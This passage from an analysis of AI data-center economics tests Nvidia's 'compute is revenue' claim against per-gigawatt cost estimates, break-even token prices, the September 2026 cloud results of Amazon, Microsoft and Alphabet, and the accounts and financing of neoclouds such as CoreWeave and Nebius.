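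The cost claim is also odd because, if a megawatt produces 30 times as many tokens, each token can become 35 times cheaper only if the megawatt becomes cheaper to equip and run. By Nvidia's own account, equipment costs have gone up. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for Grace Blackwell Ultra. They therefore find that Vera Rubin's advantage in cost is somewhat smaller than its advantage in power. Nvidia may have taken its two maximums, 30 and 35, at different speeds.

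### What a gigawatt costs

On the August call, Kress and Huang said Nvidia's sales per gigawatt were about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure covers GPUs, CPUs, several kinds of networking and Groq chips, so a customer who leaves out the Groq chips presumably pays less. Huang said the whole data center costs about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. That leaves about $20 billion for land, buildings, power, cooling and anything else the owner buys from other suppliers.

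In March, however, he had told the keynote audience that a gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years "even when you put nothing on it". He may have been including running costs, since a $20 billion site, with 8% interest on the unpaid balance and 15 years of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, comes to about $42 billion. Lockwood's estimate was far lower than either of Huang's figures. Starting from a Microsoft data center that cost $3.3 billion for 450 megawatts, he arrived at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, including chips. If Huang's August figures are right, Lockwood's objection that the revenue slide ignores capital costs is much stronger than he realized.

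Huang expects Nvidia's share to keep rising, and told an analyst that $1 trillion of compute in one gigawatt would be a "fantastic outcome" if productivity kept up. Prices for the same equipment are also rising. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

### What the site has to earn

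Suppose the owner spends $40 billion on equipment that lasts five years and $20 billion on a site that lasts 20, pays $70 per megawatt-hour for power, and has to give lenders and investors 8% a year on the money. The first year then costs:

| Cost | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | 40 ÷ 5 | 8.0 |
| Depreciation of site | 20 ÷ 20 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $70 | 0.6 |
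| Cost of capital | 8% of 60 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 14.4 |

Staff, repairs, taxes and model development are extra. The cost of capital shrinks as the owner recovers the investment, so the average over five years is about $13 billion.

Estimates by Ibarra and colleagues imply a lower figure. The researchers calculate that Vera Rubin's tokens cost $4.18 per million at 350 tokens a second, including hardware, buildings and electricity. At the throughput they report for that speed, a gigawatt would cost about $9.3 billion a year. The difference may be partly because Huang's $40 billion covers Groq chips and other extras, and because the first year is the most expensive. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin probably has to earn between $9 billion and $15 billion a year before its owner makes a profit.

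Electricity accounts for about 4% of the $14.4 billion, so doubling its price would add $0.6 billion. Owners find it hard to get enough power, but the bill is small compared with the cost of the chips. A 15% increase in Nvidia's prices would add more, raising the total to $16.1 billion. Each additional percentage point on the cost of capital adds $0.6 billion, which hurts a young company with weak credit more than a hyperscaler.

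The biggest uncertainties are how long the equipment keeps earning and how much of its output finds a buyer. Using CoreWeave's throughput at 300 tokens a second, the owner would need to collect the following amounts per million output tokens to cover the first year's cost:

| Useful life of equipment | First-year cost ($ billion) | 100% utilization | 80% utilization | 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
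| 3 years | 19.7 | $6.49 | $8.12 | $10.82 |
| 5 years | 14.4 | $4.74 | $5.92 | $7.90 |
| 7 years | 12.1 | $3.99 | $4.98 | $6.65 |

At Nvidia's $6 price, a site with five-year equipment covers its costs if it sells about four-fifths of its output. At $3 it loses money in every case in the table. An owner could sell at $3 by serving each user more slowly, which lets the chips produce more tokens in total. This is why Nvidia's tiers pair low prices with slow service. A model larger than DeepSeek R1 would require higher prices.

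The same arithmetic can test Huang's claim that with the wrong architecture, "even if it's free, it's not cheap enough". In the example, Nvidia's equipment costs $11.2 billion in the first year, counting depreciation and the capital tied up in it. If a rival's free chips produced half as many tokens from the same power, the owner would still pay the same amount for the site and electricity. Nvidia's system would therefore be the better choice only if the extra tokens sold for more than $11.2 billion, which means the site would need revenue above $22.4 billion a year with Nvidia's equipment. If the free chips produced only a quarter as many tokens, the threshold would be about $15 billion. Huang's claim is therefore true only if the difference in efficiency is large enough and the site earns enough revenue.

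### When better chips bring in more revenue

Since power is fixed, a new generation of chips raises a site's revenue only if prices fall more slowly than throughput grows. When throughput doubles, a 50% fall in price cancels the gain. The owner needs prices to fall by less than that, because the new chips also cost more. On the same assumptions, with Nvidia's share at $25 billion and the rest of the site still at $20 billion, a Blackwell site costs $10.2 billion in its first year. A Vera Rubin site therefore needs 41% more revenue to earn the same amount per dollar of cost.

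| Throughput of Vera Rubin relative to Blackwell | Price fall that cancels the gain in revenue | Largest price fall that still covers the higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (up to 100 tokens a second per user) | 50% | 29% |
| 4 times (around 200 tokens a second per user) | 75% | 65% |
| 30 times (Nvidia's maximum for coding agents) | 97% | 95% |

An owner of older chips is in a worse position, because prices can fall while the chips' output stays the same. If prices dropped by 65%, a Blackwell site that had just been covering its annual costs of $10.2 billion would take in $3.6 billion. It would be worth keeping open, since electricity costs only $0.6 billion. Replacing the chips with Vera Rubin at four times the throughput would bring in another $10.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $11.2 billion cost of the new equipment. So the old chips might run for years without ever earning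 back what the owner paid for them.

Prices rose in 2026, however. Kress reported in May that H100 rents had risen 20%. Rents are in some ways a better guide than the list prices of tokens, because an H100 is the same chip as before, while a token from a new model may be worth more than one from its predecessor. But higher rents don't necessarily mean that each token became more expensive. If better software let an H100 produce 50% more tokens, the rental cost per token would fall by 20% even with rent 20% higher. Even so, owners earned more revenue from the same power, as expected from Huang's argument.

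The 2026 rents date from a shortage, before Vera Rubin had arrived in quantity. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's first $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales would equip only about half a gigawatt. Spending nine-tenths of the roughly $740 billion implied by its fiscal 2028 forecast on Vera Rubin sites at the same price would equip about 17 gigawatts in one year, each producing at least twice as many tokens as a gigawatt of Blackwell. Demand for agents may well grow fast enough to absorb all of this capacity, but owners can't use the 2026 rents to predict what a token will sell for in 2028, when they will still have to recover most of the cost of much of that equipment.

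### Could a data center pay for itself in a year?

Huang had heard that $50 billion data centers were returning their investment in less than a year. By the same figures, a $60 billion site would have to take in $60.6 billion in twelve months to cover the investment and its electricity, before paying any staff. That is about four times the break-even figure.

With CoreWeave's throughput at 300 tokens a second, the owner would have to sell every token for about $20 per million, more than three times Nvidia's "high" price. Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply that a gigawatt holds roughly 298,000 GPUs. If so, a cloud company that rents them out would need about $23 an hour for each one, around the clock. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning a GPU costs $3.57 an hour.

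In Nvidia's keynote model, a Vera Rubin site brings in $150 billion a year and recovers its cost in about five months. But Vera Rubin had only just begun shipping when Huang spoke, so any data center that had already paid for itself must have been using older chips. In the same model, a Blackwell site brings in $30 billion a year if it sells every token, so a $50 billion data center would need about 20 months to recover its cost. Software improvements since March could have shortened this somewhat, but Huang's remark was more optimistic than the most optimistic estimate Nvidia had published for the chips then in use.

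Huang may have heard about an easier way to recover the money in a year. A company that adds GPUs to a building it already owns might count only part of the cost. A lab that rents a gigawatt might take in more from users that year than it pays in rent, and the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is more directly comparable to rent. The lab could then have an excellent margin, but the cloud company that bought the equipment would not yet have recovered most of its $60 billion.

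## Large cloud companies that rent out computing

In August 2026, Kress pointed to the hyperscalers' faster growth and wider margins as evidence that more compute brings in more revenue. She also cited a cloud backlog above $2 trillion and expected the top five to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

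Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, are good companies for checking this because they buy chips and rent out the computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In late October, all three published results for the quarter ended September 30, one quarter after the one Kress was describing.

### The September 2026 quarter

| $ billion | Amazon (AWS) | Microsoft (Azure) | Alphabet (Google Cloud) |
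|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Same measure, previous quarter | 37% | 43% | 82% |
| Operating margin (year earlier) | 38.7% (34.5%) | 49.8% (48.9%), whole company | 36.2% (23.7%) |
| Operating income, whole company | 28.1 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| Capital expenditure, whole company | 75.9 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| Capital expenditure expected for 2026 | 220 | 170 | 200 |
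| Depreciation, whole company | – | – | 8.4, up 49% |
| Free cash flow, whole company | −42.4 over 12 months | – | −9.1 in the quarter, +19.7 over 12 months |
| Backlog | 578 | 677 | 568 |
| Executives on capacity | Customers take it almost as fast as Amazon installs it | Demand exceeds supply | "Extraordinary demand" for Google's own chips |

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation but before interest and tax. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment. A dash marks a figure not compared here.

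Kress's description of revenue also fits the later quarter, when growth sped up at three large cloud businesses at once, though this is rare for businesses of their size. Amazon (2026) reported AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years. Azure beat analysts' forecast of 44.8% growth, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) in the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), after growing 82% in the quarter covered by StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026).

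AWS's margin improved by about four percentage points, but the gain looks larger because Amazon (2025) had included severance costs in the year-earlier figure. Microsoft's margin covers Office and Windows as well as Azure. Its gross profit, or revenue minus the direct cost of delivering products, rose about 17% while revenue rose 19%, as 智通财经's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026) reports, so its gross margin fell. Those direct costs include most of the depreciation of cloud servers. Microsoft's operating margin still widened because its other costs, such as research, sales and administration, grew much more slowly than revenue.

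Google Cloud had by far the largest improvement, with operating income tripling to $11.1 billion. About 48 cents of each dollar of added revenue became operating income. But the segment's results don't include all of Google's AI costs. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion. Together, the two segments earned $9.7 billion more than Alphabet as a whole. The difference is the cost of everything Alphabet reports outside them, including the development of its general AI models. Google Cloud collects revenue when customers use Gemini, Google's main family of models, but Alphabet records much of the cost of creating Gemini outside the segment.

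### Cash flow

In February, when Vivek Arya asked whether cloud companies could keep raising their spending, Huang said he was confident their cash flow would grow. He was right about operating cash flow. Amazon's rose 29% to $168.3 billion over twelve months. But its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the same period, and its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

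Alphabet's cash from operations fell 13% to $42.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Tax payments, unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items accounted for the fall. Over the first nine months of 2026, cash from operations still grew 13% to $127.1 billion, but Alphabet spent about $4.8 billion more than that on property and equipment.

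Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, and it bought back no stock. It had announced in June that it was raising $84.8 billion in equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet expects capital expenditure to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

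Microsoft is in a more comfortable position. Its capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, and the $39.4 billion of this that it paid in cash was less than its operating income. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that it also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects capital expenditure to rise to more than $50 billion in the following quarter. It also reports that about three-quarters of the September quarter's total went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which Microsoft will have to replace within a few years to keep the revenue.

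### Why margins can widen while cash runs out

A cloud company pays for equipment up front and collects rent over several years, as in the first invented example. It records depreciation only once the equipment is in service. When spending is rising quickly, cash flow therefore reflects today's larger purchases while profit still reflects the smaller ones of earlier years.

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation. If three-quarters of its spending goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, that quarter's purchases would add about $2.1 billion to quarterly depreciation once everything is running. On the same assumptions, the purchases of the last four quarters, $160 billion in all, would add $6.5 billion a quarter, yet Alphabet's quarterly depreciation has risen by only $2.8 billion in a year. Part of the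 difference is older equipment that Alphabet has finished writing off. Much of the rest is probably construction in progress and machines not yet switched on.

If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter for five years, depreciation on those purchases would reach about $42 billion a quarter, which is more than the whole company's current operating income. Alphabet's revenue would grow during that time, and the investment makes sense only if it grows a great deal.

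There is a second effect, which depends on how rents change as equipment ages. In this invented example, a cloud company pays $100 for equipment and rents it out for less each year as better chips appear:

| Invented figures, $ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 40 | 36 | 30 | 22 | 17 | 145 |
| Running costs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
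| Profit | 15 | 11 | 5 | −3 | −8 | 20 |

Over its life, the equipment earns a margin of 14%. If the company doubles its purchases every year, more than half of its equipment is always in its first year, when the rent is highest, so the company as a whole reports a margin of 30%. It also runs out of cash, because rent minus running costs covers only about 60% of what it spends on new equipment. If the company then holds its purchases steady for five years, the margin falls to 14% and cash flow turns positive, even though the equipment is no different.

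Alphabet's capital expenditure has roughly doubled year over year in each of the last four quarters, and Microsoft's cash spending more than doubled in the latest one, so the example is fairly close to their situation. When spending grows this fast, a widening margin is weak evidence about what the equipment will earn over its whole life. The effect would disappear if rents did not fall with age, and in 2026 rents on older GPUs rose. If that continues, today's margins are a fair guide to later ones, but the shortage would have to last for most of the equipment's life.

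The lag can also reduce the cloud companies' margins. If customers take months to fill a new data center, the company records full depreciation while earning little revenue. Neither AWS nor Google Cloud currently shows any sign of this, which fits the executives' accounts of customers waiting for capacity.

### New revenue compared with spending

A rough test of "compute is revenue" is to compare the yearly revenue a cloud has added with what its parent company spent. The table shows the increase in quarterly cloud revenue, multiplied by four, beside capital expenditure in two periods. Amazon's spending is net of sales and incentives.

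| $ billion | New yearly cloud revenue | Spending in the same 12 months | Spending in the 12 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 211 | 116 |
| Alphabet | 62 | 160 | 78 |

Amazon added about 25 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar it spent in the same period, and Alphabet added about 39 cents. If the new revenue came mainly from data centers paid for a year earlier, the figures are 45 cents and 80 cents. The true figures are presumably in between, since some chips start bringing in revenue within weeks and some buildings take years.

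The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example cost $60 billion and had to earn $14.4 billion in its first year, or 24 cents per dollar spent. Both companies are at or above that level on either measure, which is decent support for Huang. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the figures are totals for the whole company. Amazon's capital expenditure also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and Alphabet's covers the machines behind Search and YouTube.

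In other respects the comparison is too favorable. It attributes all of the growth to new equipment, although some came from software, security products and ordinary computing. The 24-cent figure excludes the costs of staff and model development. The cloud companies also have to keep the new revenue for years to recover what they spent. Neither company comes close to the one-year payback that Huang said he had heard about, since even the highest of the four figures is 80 cents of revenue, before any costs, for each dollar spent.

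Some of Alphabet's revenue also comes from selling hardware rather than renting out data centers. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has begun to sell complete TPU systems that customers install in their own buildings. Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the quarter. A sale brings in revenue at once, while a rental would spread it over years. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that cloud growth without TPU systems was still "very, very strong" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). He gave no figure, and until Alphabet publishes one, the 103% growth in Google Cloud sales is a poor measure of how much Alphabet's own data centers earn.

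### What the backlog contains

The three companies together report a backlog of about $1.8 trillion, most of the industry total that Nvidia cites. AWS's backlog equals about three years of its revenue at the current rate, and Alphabet's equals more than four and a half years of Google Cloud revenue. Microsoft's backlog covers its commercial software as well as Azure.

The cloud companies' backlogs have grown rapidly. Google Cloud's was $155 billion a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. AWS's backlog has at least doubled, as 鲍 (2026) reports from Amazon's call with analysts in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Microsoft's rose 73%, although its new commercial orders in the quarter fell 12% from a year before, when a very large Azure contract had inflated them.

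Backlog is better evidence of demand than a sales forecast because customers have signed contracts for it. But the cloud company has also made a promise, and it has to build the capacity before it can collect the money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has made $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started. Some of this is for Search, YouTube and video rights, so the full amount should not be compared with the backlog. Alphabet still has to meet these commitments if a cloud customer defaults.

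It therefore matters who the customers are. In January 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog. OpenAI had thus promised about $280 billion, more than the current annual revenue of Microsoft's entire cloud business. The share may have changed since. A backlog in which one young company makes up nearly half is much riskier than one of the same size spread over thousands of banks, retailers and governments.

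How much of the backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear at Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon included OpenAI in its list of new AWS agreements for the quarter, and Kurian put AI labs first when he listed the sources of demand for TPUs. Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. The contract is only 3% of the total, but Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture, so Alphabet is partly its own customer.

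The cloud companies also have a financial interest in the labs. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's investments in OpenAI reduced its profit by about $3.1 billion. Because of these swings, operating income is a better guide than net profit here. The investments also mean that some of the money the labs spend on cloud computing may have come from the cloud companies themselves. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, promising to pay if the tenants of those buildings cannot.

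The contracts are still real. OpenAI and Anthropic have users, and their ability to pay what they have promised depends on their own revenue. But the backlog is not independent proof that compute pays for itself while so much of it comes from labs that need to raise money to pay their bills.

### Amazon's order for two million GPUs

Nvidia and Amazon announced in August that AWS would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs. Verdict (2026) reports that the companies plan to do this in 2027 and 2028. Kress, however, told analysts that the work would start that quarter and run until the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2029, a quarter that ends in July 2028. The companies will also build AI factories for the US government, with 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure.

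Neither company gave a price, but Nvidia's other figures allow an estimate. On the same call, Kress described a site in Ohio where 4.25 gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. SemiAnalysis's figures imply slightly fewer GPUs per gigawatt. Two million GPUs would therefore need about 6 to 7 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would receive roughly $230 billion to $270 billion if Amazon bought only Vera Rubin and everything Nvidia sells with it. The actual figure is probably lower, because Amazon has its own networking equipment and the agreement includes connecting Nvidia's systems to it.

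Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended spending on this scale in October. He said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers are gobbling it up". He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to exceed $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He also said AI leads customers to spend more on everything else AWS sells. Customers who move their data to AWS want to run AI models near it, and the models then use more ordinary computing, storage and networking. Kurian says the same of Google's customers, whose agents need storage and databases. If that is right, a GPU brings in more than its own rent, and the usual calculation understates what it earns.

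AWS could cover the cost of the order if it grew as fast as Jassy forecasts. On the earlier assumptions, 6 to 7 gigawatts of Vera Rubin would cost between $80 billion and $100 billion in the first year of full operation, counting depreciation, electricity and the cost of capital. AWS now takes in $184 billion a year. Two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion, so the sites that hold these GPUs would have to bring in roughly half of the increase to cover their costs. This is ambitious, but no more so than the forecast itself. If AWS grew 20% a year instead, it would add only $81 billion over the same two years, and the order would use up all of it.

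Jassy also called AI the opportunity of a lifetime and argued that Amazon has to invest to remain the leader, a reason that does not depend on the return from any particular chip. The order is therefore better evidence that Amazon expects heavy demand than that each GPU will be very profitable.

Amazon named Nvidia among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the quarter. Nvidia's engineers presumably need the computing capacity, but the arrangement means that some of AWS's revenue comes from a company that sells it chips.

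### Revenue from chips that Nvidia doesn't make

At the rate Jassy gave, Amazon installs about 2.25 million AI chips a year. The Nvidia order averages about 1 million a year. That order is in addition to earlier ones, but a good part of the remaining chips must be Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and for Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, have grown more than twentyfold in a year. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027.

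Google Cloud, the fastest-growing of the three, has gone further with its own chips than Amazon. It has more than 100 significant TPU customers and has started to supply TPU systems through other providers, including Oracle. *Nvidia doubles its revenue as demand for AI chips accelerate* (Wheatley, 2026) named Google's TPUs as part of the growing competition Nvidia faces from its own customers.

Kress's spending figure for the top five comes to about $200 billion a quarter in 2026. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $48.7 billion in its July quarter, so it receives perhaps 25% of what they spend. The rest goes to buildings, power equipment, memory, other companies' chips and chips the cloud companies design themselves. When Kress attributes the hyperscalers' faster growth to new GPU capacity, she credits Nvidia with some revenue that TPUs and Trainium brought in. The figures are therefore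 stronger evidence that compute in general is revenue than that Nvidia's compute is.

### How investors read the results

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the results and Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose around 3%. Faster cloud growth alone did not satisfy investors. Analysts disagreed about why Alphabet's shares fell. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, whom Gerut quoted, thought the cloud business had done what it was supposed to do and "The problem is everything else". He was referring to Search, where revenue growth slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter. The independent analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing Alphabet for relying on shareholders' money, which he called a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a "nobody wants it" problem.

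The accounts provide clear evidence on the second of Lango's two problems but very little on the first. Customers want the capacity. Hood said that demand still exceeded what Microsoft could supply and that prices for tokens from high-quality models had been higher than expected. If cloud companies were adding chips faster than customers could use them, prices and margins would be falling.

Microsoft's results for the quarter also suggest that revenue does not always follow purchases closely. Azure grew faster than expected even though some computing capacity Microsoft had ordered from other companies arrived late and its cash spending was about 14% below analysts' forecasts. Hood credited engineers who had freed up capacity on existing GPUs, processors and storage. Microsoft then used that capacity for Foundry, its service for building AI applications. This fits Huang's efficiency argument,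 but Microsoft got the extra output without buying more chips.

Amazon's figures show why revenue may not grow in proportion to output. The number of tokens processed by Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, grew almost 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies spent nearly 7 times as much on it. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different groups of customers, but if other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, average revenue per token fell by more than half. Customers may have moved to cheaper models or received volume discounts. Revenue still rose sharply because usage grew faster than the price fell, and AWS needs that to continue as Vera Rubin adds far more capacity.

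At 24 cents per dollar, the $1.3 trillion of capital expenditure planned for 2027 would raise the requirement to about $310 billion of new yearly revenue. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together added about $157 billion over the past year, which was a record year for Google Cloud and the best in nearly five for AWS. Some of the planned spending, including nearly all of Meta's, will go on computing that the companies use themselves, which will have to pay for itself through advertising or lower costs. Even if only half of the total were for rent, the three clouds would have to add about as much revenue again as they did in the past year to cover it.

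## Smaller GPU clouds and Nvidia's revenue guarantees

Of Nvidia's customers, neoclouds fit Huang's slogan best, because they do little except buy GPUs and rent them out. Their accounts therefore show the equipment's revenue and financing costs much more directly than a hyperscaler's do.

In August, Kress told analysts that neoclouds would have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier, according to Nvidia's transcript. At Nvidia's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, the added 5 gigawatts would mean about $125 billion in sales for Nvidia in one year.

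Kress said the customers renting this capacity included companies, AI start-ups, governments, and hyperscalers that couldn't build fast enough themselves. When a hyperscaler rents GPUs from a neocloud and sells the computing to its own customer, both report revenue from the same GPUs, so the two groups' revenue figures overlap. Hyperscalers pay reliably, but they may leave when their own data centers open.

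### CoreWeave's accounts

CoreWeave, which went public in March 2025, expects to have more than 1.85 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, nearly a quarter of Nvidia's figure for the whole group. The June figures below are from CoreWeave (2026). The September figures are from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) and *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

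| $ million | Quarter ended June 2026 | Quarter ended September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,575 | 3,661 |
| Operating costs, including depreciation | 2,624 | 3,454 |
| Operating income | −49 | 207 |
| Interest | −640 | −846 |
| Tax and other items | +63 | −70 |
| Net result | −626 | −709 |
| Cash from operations | 679 | 1,975 |
| Cash spent on equipment | 6,422 | 9,441 |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | 35,068 | 46,873 |
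| Backlog at the end of the quarter | about 104,000 | about 132,500 |

CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter grew 168% from a year earlier, faster than any hyperscaler's cloud revenue. The company still lost $709 million, compared with $110 million a year before.

In the June quarter, CoreWeave's depreciation was $1,393 million, or 54 cents of each dollar of revenue. Electricity, building leases, staff and other operating costs came to another 48 cents, so the company lost about 2 cents per dollar of revenue before interest. Interest cost another 25 cents.

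By September, CoreWeave's equipment was earning more than it cost to run and write off. Revenue rose by $1,086 million in three months and operating income improved by $256 million, but interest rose by $206 million because the company had added nearly $12 billion of debt. The net loss grew only because tax and other items, which had reduced the loss in June, increased it in September. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 24% to 19%.

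Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026), published after the June results, observed that CoreWeave was losing more per dollar of sales. This was true of its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay and some other items and had doubled from 11% to 22% of revenue in a year. But under standard accounting rules, the loss was 24% of revenue in both years.

CoreWeave's defenders can fairly say that a company growing this fast pays interest on equipment that is not yet earning revenue. CoreWeave has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power, but only about 1.7 gigawatts are running. Its forecasts also imply some progress. Interest exceeded adjusted operating income by $467 million in the September quarter, and the forecasts imply a gap of between $200 million and $400 million in the December quarter.

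A harsher test is how long CoreWeave would need to repay its debt if it stopped building. In the June quarter it kept 59 cents of each dollar of revenue before depreciation, interest and share-based pay. At that margin, revenue at the September quarter's rate would produce about $8.6 billion a year. If all of that went to lenders, at the 7.9% average interest rate that management reported, repayment would take more than seven years, longer than the six over which CoreWeave writes off its servers. The test is too harsh because it leaves out machines that some of the debt paid for and that will soon bring in revenue, but it is also too generous in assuming that today's rental prices last for seven years.

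CoreWeave's revenue rose 42% in three months, while its running capacity rose only about 13%. Some of the difference came from those higher rents, and some from capacity that opened late in the June quarter and then earned revenue for a full three months. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue and profit but not for the amount of power it would have running at the end of the year.

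### Nebius

Nebius, an Amsterdam company that emerged from the breakup of the Russian internet group Yandex, is smaller than CoreWeave and started later. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue more than quadrupled to $146 million, but it lost about $120 million, or 82 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with about 8 cents at CoreWeave. Nebius also spent nearly $1 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets that quarter, more than six times its revenue.

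The comparison slightly favors CoreWeave because Nebius was depreciating its servers over four years at the time, so $100 of equipment cost it $25 a year, compared with about $17 at CoreWeave. But most of the gap comes from scale. A young neocloud has to pay for staff, software and half-finished data centers before it has many GPUs to rent out.

Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and Nebius, and Kress said Nebius would be the first to receive Nvidia's Groq 3 systems. Investors also treat the two companies as similar risks. In one week of October 2026, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, fell 15% to 20%, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

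### What lenders charge

Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% of their value in the month before the November results, and some of its bonds were yielding more than 16%. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current market price. It shows roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay on new bonds, though its payments on existing ones don't change. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, raising the cost of capital from 8% to 16% would increase the revenue needed in the first year from $14.4 billion to $19.2 billion.

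Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, told analysts that at current yields the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027. CoreWeave was instead planning a loan tied to a set of customer contracts. Dina reports that CoreWeave expected the loan to receive an investment-grade rating, and that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%.

So lenders would charge about half as much for a loan backed by particular contracts as for one backed by CoreWeave as a whole, even though the chips and managers are the same. When contracts back the loan, the lender knows which customer owes the rent and for how long. Otherwise it has to trust that CoreWeave will keep finding customers at good prices, and in late 2026 lenders demanded a very high return for taking that risk.

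CoreWeave's customers have also begun to finance it. In the September quarter, prepayments added $2.1 billion to its cash, more than its total cash from operations. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. He said most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from customers and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

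Customers don't normally pay billions of dollars in advance for something they can easily get elsewhere, so the prepayments are good evidence that computing capacity is scarce. But if CoreWeave spends this year what customers have paid for next year's service, it will have to deliver that service without receiving that cash again.

### How long a GPU keeps earning

Whether CoreWeave can repay its lenders depends heavily on what its GPUs will earn when they are four, five or six years old.

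Owners of older chips benefited from rising rents in 2026. In May, Kress reported that rents on the H100 and the older A100 were rising. In August, Intrator said that CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, and that prices for the newest ones were "setting new highs" (Fortune, 2026). By November, management said it had raised prices by about 25% across its products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. It said prices for its Ampere and Hopper chips, the generations of the A100 and H100, had risen 30% to 50% since the June quarter.

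These remarks come from a company that sells the capacity, and they don't describe what most of its customers pay. CoreWeave rents out much of its equipment on long contracts with fixed prices, so the increases reach those GPUs only when the contracts end. More than 130,000 GPUs come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028. Intrator said that customers were already competing for them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) overstates this by saying the capacity is already taken. The renewals will be a much better test than current prices because they will show what customers pay for several-year-old chips after Vera Rubin has arrived in large numbers.

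For their accounts, owners have to estimate the useful life of their servers long before they know how long the servers will actually be useful, and their estimates differ. CoreWeave has used six years since 2023. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the fast pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years at almost the same time.

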